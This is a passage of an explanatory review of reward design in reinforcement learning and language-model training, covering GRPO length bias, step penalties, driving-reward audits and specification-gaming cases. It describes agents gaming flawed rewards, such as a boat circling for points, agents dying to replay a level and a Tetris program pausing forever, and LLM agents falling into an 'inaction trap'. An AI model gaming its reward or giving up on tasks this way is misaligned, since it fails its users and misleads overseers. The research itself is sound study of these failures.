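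These results help explain why agents with γ = 0 did well in Knox and Stone's episodic task. If a reward means "correct", it already takes the future into account, so an agent that adds up future rewards counts the future twice. An agent with γ = 0 treats each reward as a judgment of one action. Setting γ to 0 wouldn't help an agent trained by the 17 people who rewarded every step on the path, because their ratings often don't indicate which direction is right.

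### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Unlike the agents above, an agent in offline reinforcement learning learns only from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions to see what reward follows. In this setting, the reward can matter surprisingly little. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents with rewards that were zero everywhere, or with the true rewards but their signs reversed. On many benchmark datasets, the agents still learned policies that performed well and behaved safely.

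Li and colleagues explain this by both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data don't contain. They prove that this pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay, over the long term, in situations that the data cover. People who collect data tend to record sensible behaviour, so an agent that stays within the data has few ways to behave badly.

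In an invented example, a robot learns from recordings in which it walks and hardly ever falls. If every reward is zero, walking as recorded is worth 0. A fall leads to situations missing from the data, and the pessimistic learner assigns them a value below 0. The robot therefore does best to keep walking, even though the reward is the same whether it walks or falls. Reversed rewards can give the same result if the learner is pessimistic enough. If the recordings contained many falls, the learner would learn that a fall ends the episode, and a reversed reward might well make falling attractive again.

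The finding is an exception to the idea that a reward of the wrong sign ruins an agent, but it depends on the narrow data. Li and colleagues contrast it with agents that learn by interacting with their environment, which are known to be sensitive to the reward. The finding also complicates the evidence from Sun and colleagues, whose offline agents improved when every reward went up by a constant. On a dataset where an agent does well with no reward at all, a high score is weak evidence that the reward was good, much as Hopper scores were weak evidence about the classifier.

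## Experiments in training language models and the agents built on them

A language model can end its own episodes. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the question plus everything written so far. The episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. For an agent that uses tools, such as a web search or a command line, the episode is a series of tool calls, and the agent can usually stop at any point.

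In the simplest kind of training, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1. The reward is then an undiscounted goal reward, so a right answer has the same return at 100 tokens as at 10,000, and length doesn't affect the return of a wrong answer either. Even so, the length of answers often changes a lot during training.

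### Scoring answers in groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model answer the same question several times and scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With eight answers per question, the advantages are:

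| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight times in 92% of groups.

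In GRPO, giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the average reward changes too and the advantages stay the same. In Q-learning, a penalty makes tried actions look worse than untried ones, but GRPO only compares answers the model has produced, so a penalty doesn't have this effect.

Uniform groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward, can take up much of a training run. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained an agent on chains of file-handling tasks and found that 65% of GRPO's updates did nothing because every attempt had failed. DAPO, a variant that discards uniform groups and samples new ones, lowered that share only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call tools and also found that many prompts gave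 no learning signal.

Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, only this penalty can still change the model. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve, and its answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter answers incur a smaller drift penalty, which would make the drift penalty an accidental step penalty. But a model that hadn't changed would incur no drift penalty at any length, so this can't be the whole explanation.

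### Penalties for bad actions, and the inaction trap

Li and Shi propose giving uniform groups a signal by scoring how the agent behaved along the way. They consider an agent that makes phone calls for a user. If it settles a billing dispute, it earns the same outcome reward whether it called during business hours or in the middle of the night. A program can easily check the time of a call, but not whether the conversation is making progress.

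One method checks every action against fixed rules. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, and one that meets a requirement, such as checking a precondition, gets a credit. The method normalises these scores separately from the outcome reward, so that neither makes the other negligible. If four attempts to fix a bug all fail but only one of them deletes files, all four get the same outcome reward, but the one that deletes files also gets a penalty.

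The method was tested on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing shell commands. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and it was trained five times under each reward.

| Average ± standard deviation | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.122 ± 0.076 | 0.097 ± 0.060 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
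| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The fall in violations is large compared with the variation between runs. The agent also took more productive actions, so it hadn't avoided violations simply by doing less. The difference in success is within the noise, but success was so low that the test gives little evidence about whether the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's success. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit. In simpler simulated tasks, where success was high, the full method brought violations close to zero with little loss of success.

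A separate experiment left out the outcome reward and only penalized the model for each step that produced an error. The model, which had 30 billion parameters, tried to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In all three runs, success fell to essentially zero, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting proofs. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

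Under a penalty alone, a flawless proof and doing nothing both return 0, so doing nothing is not the single best policy they describe, though it is much easier to learn. Suppose each error loses 0.1 points, and a beginner makes five errors per attempt and finishes one proof in five. With the penalty alone, the beginner's average return is −0.5. Adding an outcome reward of 1 point for a finished proof makes a flawless proof the only best policy, but the beginner still averages −0.3, which is worse than doing nothing. A beginner could therefore still learn to give up if the penalty is too large.

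Li and Shi give four design rules for avoiding the trap:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the correct action in training, and that it can't game the check.

The first rule is a reason not to use an ordinary step penalty when the agent can quit, because quitting is the surest way to stop taking unproductive steps. The evidence for the third rule is mixed. With a credit for progress added to the penalty in the Lean experiment, one run reached full success, but the other two still collapsed.

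For the fourth, they compared a fixed rule with a judge, a copy of the same model that looked for violations. The judge caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of innocent actions. Agents trained on its verdicts still averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with the fixed rule averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33. The success rate's standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs implies that one run succeeded completely and the other two not at all, so the rule's advantage in success comes from a single run.

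Rules that are easy to check can still be the wrong rules. In a simulated airline customer service task, general rules, such as confirming before making a call, led the agent to stop making risky calls within a few updates. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided this but did no better on average than the outcome reward alone.

Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls for its users. A coding agent did the planning, experiments and writing, while the two authors directed and reviewed the work by voice. The preprint openly reports failed runs, but its results need independent replication.

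### Longer wrong answers by accident

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers during training. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason more deeply. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed to another possible cause: GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens.

Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, divided equally among its tokens. Each token gets −0.01 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages the long answer's tokens less. A right answer with an advantage of +1 gets more encouragement per token if it is short, so right answers tend to become shorter while wrong ones become longer.

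The bias comes from the update, since the reward still does not depend on length. Liu and colleagues derive the correct update from the expected return, and it gives every token full weight. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), therefore drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

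A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after progress had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter in tests, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the division by length. The same division appeared in all five open-source PPO implementations checked, although the standard PPO formula doesn't include it.

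Fatemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about PPO by a different argument. PPO commonly spreads the reward on the last token back over earlier tokens, multiplying it by a factor λ (lambda) for each token back. With λ = 0.95, these amounts add up to about 20 times the final reward, however long the answer is. A wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 therefore averages about −0.1 per token at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000. They conclude that PPO favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter ones when rewards are positive.

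The theorem assumes that:

- there is no discounting, and the only reward comes on the last token
- λ is below 1
- the program averages the loss (the quantity that training minimises) over the answer's length
- the model's predictions of the return change little from one token to the next

The bias again comes from the update, unlike the case of the lost robot, where discounting a final penalty made delay the best policy.

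To test the theorem, researchers trained a model on four problems it couldn't solve, and every answer received a reward of −0.5. The answers grew longer as the loss shrank. This correlation is weak evidence, because the loss is divided by answer length and would shrink no matter what made the answers longer. The growth itself is more informative, since the model was never rewarded for a correct answer. In another experiment, on problems the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO.

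Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO, objecting that a longer answer has more terms to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. The total is the same in the example above, since 100 × −0.01 and 1,000 × −0.001 both equal −1. But training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, and each token in the long answer still gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short answer gets. GRPO's update therefore still seems biased compared with the correct update derived from the expected return.

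Their own explanation is that every finished wrong answer includes an end token, and training makes that token less likely at that point, so the model tends to keep writing. Dr. GRPO would also make the end token less likely there. With the correct update, though, pushes towards longer and shorter answers should cancel on average unless an answer's length is related to whether it is right.

How much the division by length matters in practice is less settled:

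- *RL in Name Only? (2025)* makes the same argument about GRPO. In its experiments, a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained only on right ones.
- *R²PO (2026)* reports a small effect early in training. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to 100 school-level maths problems had grown from 281 to 295 tokens on average, and right answers had stayed at 212.
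- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (2026)* argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance within a GRPO update, so the bias has no very significant effect there. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that works with the probabilities of whole answers.
- *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization (2026)* accepts the bias but points out that Dr. GRPO's correction makes updates noisier.

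Answers don't always get longer under GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning (2026)*, a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about sound ended up giving extremely short answers with no reasoning.

Sometimes the reward itself favours length, and correcting the update rule alone wouldn't fix that. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs (2026)* describes chat models trained on human preferences, where GRPO could raise the reward by making answers unnecessarily long. Under GRPO, one model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales the rewards, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a chat benchmark still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

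### Making answers shorter on purpose

The simplest way to shorten a model's answers is to subtract a little reward for every token, which is a step penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A 6,000-token attempt then loses 0.6 points, so a model with less than a 60% chance of success does better on average by stopping at once.

GRPO can make this worse. If a group contains four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and every token is penalized, their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these numbers are the same whether the penalty is 0.1 points per token or a billionth of a point. On a problem that the model can't yet solve, even a tiny penalty therefore trains it to give shorter wrong answers as strongly as a large one would. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer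 is wrong.

Researchers have designed penalties that interfere less with hard problems. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several of them. One, called RLOO-LP, applies only to right answers:

reward for a right answer = 1 − α × S((length − average length) / standard deviation of length)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The average and standard deviation come from the lengths of the right answers to the same question. With α = 0.5, a right answer of average length earns 0.75 and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.63. A wrong answer always earns 0, so when α is below 1 the model never gains by giving up.

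Another method, ALP, penalises wrong answers too, but adjusts the strength to the difficulty of the question:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × length × max(accuracy, 1/G)

Accuracy is the share of right answers to that question, G is the number of answers in the group, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.0001 and G = 8, a 6,000-token attempt at a question with 50% accuracy loses 0.3 points but earns 0.5 on average, so it is worth making. If the chance of success is only 1%, the attempt loses 0.075 points and earns 0.01 on average, so stopping at once is better. The adjustment keeps long attempts worthwhile on moderately hard questions but not on the hardest ones.

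Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with penalties of different strengths. Accuracy often rose with answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, one model trained with the best setting of ALP scored 24.7% and used about 6,600 tokens per answer. Trained without a penalty, the same model scored 19.5% and used over 12,000. For another model, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better. Nohara and colleagues conclude that the right strength depends on the method and the model, and that finding it still takes a manual search.

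They also looked at why longer answers can be less accurate. For each problem, they took many answers from the same model and found the most common one. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. A user who takes the most common of many answers may therefore want longer answers than one who asks only once.

Other designs treat right and wrong answers differently. *Learning When to Stop (2025)* penalises length only in right answers, so as not to discourage more effort on difficult questions. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models (2025)*, a survey, describes AutoThink, which also penalises length in right answers but rewards it in wrong ones. This deliberately produces the same pattern as GRPO's accidental bias.

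Fatemi and colleagues shortened models' answers without a length penalty. They took two reasoning models that had finished their main training and trained them further with PPO on just eight maths problems that the models could sometimes solve.

| Test | 1.5B model, accuracy (%) | 1.5B model, tokens | 7B model, accuracy (%) | 7B model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
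| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Answers became 54% shorter on average for the smaller model and 40% shorter for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On the three maths tests, both models lost between 1 and 3 percentage points, which may be acceptable given how much shorter the answers became.

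They also argue that short answers are naturally more accurate, because right answers were much shorter than wrong ones in every model they tested. For the smaller model on MATH-500, right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519. But hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that a shorter answer to the same problem is more likely to be right.

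### Limiting tool calls and turns

An agent's tool calls take time and often money, so designers have also tried to reduce them. OTC, a 2025 method, rewards the agent for answering correctly with few tool calls. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that OTC reduces unnecessary calls without making answers less accurate. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that if the penalty is strong early in training, the agent may stop trying tools before it learns when they help. This would be a milder form of the inaction trap, since the agent would still answer but without looking anything up.

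One way to reduce that risk is to penalise only excessive calls. *Synthesize and Reward (2026)* sets a budget based on the number of calls in a reference solution. With its example setting, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and the penalty begins with the seventh. Without the penalty, the reward would favour making as many calls as possible, because it gives credit for completing required steps and each extra call is another chance to match one. On training examples that need no tool, the agent earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise.

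*ToolCUA (2026)* trains agents that can either click through a computer's menus or call a tool that does the same job. It rewards the agent for using tools on tasks where they help and for not using them where they don't. Someone has to label in advance which tasks benefit from tools, but the agent then has no general reason to avoid tools. Another part of the reward favours short paths, which encourages the agent to replace a long series of clicks with one call.

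Li and Shi tested a plain per-step penalty on their file-handling tasks, and it slowed learning. They think such a penalty is useful only for very long tasks.

### Rewarding steps in the reasoning

An outcome reward is the same for an answer with one slip near the end as for one that was wrong from the start. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the teacher, to find the first mistake in each wrong answer. Tokens from that point on get GRPO's usual negative advantage, while tokens before it get zero. The method then shifts all the advantages so that they average zero across the group.

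If two of eight answers are right, GRPO gives every token of a wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. When the error in a wrong answer starts halfway through, the new method gives each token 0 in the first half and −0.58 in the second, before the final shift. These values still depend on the outcome scores, so, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

The teacher could improve training just by judging answers better than the automatic checker does. To test this, Han and colleagues included a control in which the teacher only decided whether each answer was right. The table shows average test scores with their strongest teacher.

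| Model and subject | Outcome reward | Teacher judges the whole answer | Teacher finds the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 61.68 | 62.37 | 65.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 24.20 | 24.83 | 25.96 |
| Phi-4-mini, maths | 49.78 | 49.86 | 51.73 |
| Phi-4-mini, coding | 21.72 | 24.94 | 24.93 |

In maths, nearly all of the improvement came from locating the mistake. For Phi-4-mini in coding, the control did just as well, so the benefit there came simply from having a teacher. Han and colleagues claim that their method was best in every setting, but the Phi-4-mini coding result narrowly contradicts this.

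The researchers also tried giving the correct part of a wrong answer the same positive advantage as a right answer. The average answer length then rose from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, and the maths score fell from 65.66 to 63.98. Under this rule, the model can earn credit by adding safe, unnecessary steps before it reaches the hard part of a problem, which is a form of survival bias. The researchers avoided this by giving tokens in the correct part of a wrong answer zero advantage.

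Li and Shi tested rewards for progress on Lean proofs, where a program can measure progress exactly. A Lean proof is finished when no goals remain, so they gave a credit each time the number of remaining goals fell. They call this credit a potential, but normalise it separately from the outcome reward, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't automatically apply.

Over five runs each with and without the credit, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 updates with it and 7.0 without it, and both versions ended at almost the same level. With a 30-billion-parameter model, three of the five runs on the outcome reward alone broke down, while none of those with the credit did. A more cautious training algorithm prevented the breakdowns but needed 19.2 updates, compared with 5.4 with the credit. An earlier pilot showed a much larger benefit, but the effect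 reversed when the experiment was repeated, so the paper reports only the results from five runs.

The same idea failed in software repair, where the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that now pass. Two-thirds of the 48 problems examined had only one failing test, so partial progress was impossible. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts without getting any test to pass. Every attempt therefore had the same progress score, leaving no differences within the group to compare.

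A smaller model then received credits for running tests and editing code, and penalties for repeating failed commands. It ran more tests and made more edits, but still fixed almost no bugs. Its behaviour hardly changed under the outcome reward alone.

In the hardest test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions. No reward worked, not even one for reading the access file, because the agent never read it and so never earned that reward. After the researchers added a single demonstration to the training, the agent learned to complete the task every time.

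## Audits of published reward functions and reports of failures

Most of the rewards described so far came from researchers who were studying rewards. Two research teams, with some members in common, have studied the rewards people write when they just want an agent to do a task, by checking published papers or watching designers at work.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in driving. For ten arbitrarily chosen papers, they worked out the whole reward function, usually by writing to the researchers.

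The audit used eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for means as well as outcomes, without a safe method? | 13 of 19 papers clearly paid for means |
| Does it rank behaviour as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept a sensible amount of risk? | None of the 9 did |
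| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | One known case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had |
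| Does the paper describe the task completely? | 1 of 10 did |

The papers weren't chosen for their faults, so these counts give some idea of how common the faults were in this field at the time, though the sample is small and now several years old. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still criticized driving researchers for putting too little emphasis on reward design.

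The terms that scored means rather than ends included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied ten papers closely, including eight of the 13. None of those eight separated its guidance from its true reward or discussed whether the guidance could change the best policy.

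### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking place with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car. In one of the ten papers a collision seemed impossible, which left nine rewards to compare.

One of the seven that failed comes from a paper by Jianyu Chen and colleagues about driving through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car loses 0.1 points and earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5. Above 5 metres per second, the speed reward falls. The car also loses 10 points for a collision, 1 for leaving its lane and a small amount for steering. The episode ends when the car arrives, crashes, leaves its lane or reaches the 50-second limit.

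Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres, driven at 5 metres per second with no steering penalty. Arriving then takes 250 steps, and the undiscounted returns are:

- crash halfway: 125 × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 = 601.5
- stay parked: 500 × (−0.1) = −50
- arrive: 250 × (5 − 0.1) = 1,225

The two penalties for the crash cancel the reward from less than a quarter of a second of driving. Staying parked would score higher only if the collision penalty were above 661.5 instead of 10. Crashing still scores higher with discounting. With the paper's γ of 0.99 per decision and a decision every 0.4 seconds, crashing scores about 520 and staying parked about −29.

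The best policy under this reward still avoids crashing, because a crash stops the car from collecting more reward and arriving earns twice as much. The same is true of the other six rewards that failed. The check shows how the rewards rank imperfect drivers. Chen and colleagues' reward gives a higher return for setting off and crashing halfway than for not setting off, so a learner that compared only those two options would choose to drive.

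Survival bias could also have been a problem, because a car that circled the roundabout for the full 50 seconds would collect 2,450 points, twice as many as one that arrived. The episode ends when the car strays from its set route, which prevents this.

### How much risk a step penalty buys

The reward that Isele and colleagues used for crossing an intersection passed the second check. It subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. If crossing takes 4 seconds and the time limit is 20 seconds, the return is −10.1 for crashing halfway, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for getting across, which ranks the three outcomes correctly.

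Knox and colleagues then asked how likely a crash would have to be before staying put became the better choice. If p is the chance of arriving, the two options are equal when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. On a crossing about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

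The step penalty affects this break-even point because only the penalty gives waiting a negative return. Isele and colleagues set the time limit at 60 seconds for scenes where the car's view was blocked. If crossing still took 4 seconds, staying put would return −3, and driving would have the higher expected return whenever the chance of arriving was above 65%. With no time limit, a car that waited for more than 202 seconds would lose more than one that crashed halfway. Lengthening the time limit therefore makes the reward favour driving at a higher risk of collision, which a designer may not expect.

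A realistic collision penalty could teach a beginner never to move, much like the inaction trap in language-model agents. Knox and colleagues accept this danger, but they don't think the true reward should be made lenient to suit a learner that still drives badly. They suggest starting with a driver that is already fairly good, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the best policy is the one the designer intended.

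The crash comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops the idea into a score for how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviour matches a person's. The score could mislead a designer if the person states preferences they don't really hold.

### Thirty people and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write rewards. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. The paper calls them "experts", which slightly overstates their experience, since all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth.

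The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry on as many steps as possible. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the agent can't gain anything by shortening or prolonging it.

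Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added guidance.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the task. The rewards led to the right behaviour in 83% of cases when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% (16 of the 30 rewards) therefore failed in at least one layout they were supposed to handle. The test required equal scores, so even a reward whose best policy was only slightly worse would have failed.

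One participant gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant each state is.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 points on most steps. If it reaches the food before getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps and gain an extra 0.7 points per step, or 7 in total. It then walks nine steps back while hungry and thirsty, losing 1.3 points per step compared with staying, or 11.7 in total. Even a successful trip leaves the agent almost 5 points worse off than staying. If the food were three steps away, the walk back would lose only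 3.9 points, and a successful trip would gain about 3 points overall.

Most participants (83%) described choosing rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this approach the main cause of the wrong rewards. Untrained people in Knox and Stone's experiments gave feedback the same way, so some experience with reinforcement learning evidently doesn't stop people from doing this.

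### Rewards fitted to one learner

Participants tried about four different rewards each and usually kept editing even after they had found one that worked. Booth and colleagues tested whether this editing tuned the reward to the algorithm the participant was using. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in at least the easier layout, they retrained agents on all the rewards each had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an earlier reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of these algorithms.

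This definition of overfitting is quite loose. The earlier reward had to do clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm, and "clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 4 more per 200-step episode. Some differences were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

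In a separate experiment with no human designers, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

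The team had removed only the most obviously wrong rewards from that set. When the discount factor changed, part of the disagreement may have arisen because a different policy became the best one, and not from learning. Changing the learning rate can't change which policy is best, yet the correlation across learning rates was just as low (0.11).

The comparison between algorithms is cleaner because it used 107 rewards from the participants, all of which made the right policy optimal in the easier layouts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, the agent spent about 46 steps per episode without hunger when trained with DDQN, and practically none when trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method.

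Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one small task. It is still a reason for caution about any experiment that compares two rewards using only one learner at one setting, including several described earlier.

### A boat that never finished its race

Reports of individual failures can establish that a failure happens, and a good report also shows why. They can't show how often it happens, because hardly anyone writes up a reward that worked as expected. The best-known collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is even more selective. According to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced it, the collection is for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Knox and colleagues dislike such terms because they blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

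OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first source for what is probably the most famous failure, a boat race in the game *CoastRunners*. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but they score by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for progress. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

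Suppose each lap earns k points and takes s seconds, finishing the course normally earns P points, and the agent has T seconds. Ignoring discounting, circling wins when

kT/s > P

A bonus for finishing would have to make up the difference, which grows with the episode length T, so a bonus that works in a short episode may fail in a longer one. Rewarding each target only once would remove the loop altogether. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, human feedback or experience with similar games, but didn't report testing any of these on the boat.

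Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. That explains the loop, and also why the bicycle rode in circles. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers assumed would reflect finishing the race. Making the reward for targets potential-based would therefore have helped only if someone had first written a reward for finishing.

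This is a first-hand report from the people who trained the agent. It doesn't say how many training runs ended this way.

### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, a bird earns points by eating seed and knocking out a coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that let themselves be killed near the end of the first level. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites that paper as the source, though Saunders and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues.

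The list explains the behaviour as a way to avoid losing on Level 2. Saunders and colleagues give a different reason. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more than it can on Level 2. Losing a life costs no points, so dying pays when

points from replaying Level 1 > points the agent would earn on Level 2 instead

How much reward an agent can earn on Level 2 depends on its skill. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets no practice at it. Saunders and colleagues call this behaviour a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. The reward may well have made the right policy optimal in this case, but the learner failed to find it.

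They tried a fix as part of a wider study of how to prevent disastrous actions. An agent that died on Level 1 received a penalty 15,000 points larger than the best total score agents had achieved, so the points from replaying the level couldn't make up for it. Deaths became much rarer, but their rate didn't appear to fall to zero.

A simpler test in *Pong* suggests one reason why such a penalty can fail. Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent for trying to enter an off-limits area near the bottom of the screen. A trained classifier blocked each attempt, so they could count attempts safely. A skilled agent still made about one attempt every 80 games. The rate fell to about one in 300 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also stopped making random moves. The agent seemed to forget the penalty after avoiding it for a while, and relearned it only by receiving it again.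 A neural network can therefore take an action even when the penalty is large enough to make it a bad choice.

### Pausing before the last piece

The *Tetris* case comes from Tom Murphy's 2013 paper *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*. His program, PlayFun, analyzed a person's play to find which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them. It played *Tetris* badly, and just before the piece that would have lost the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

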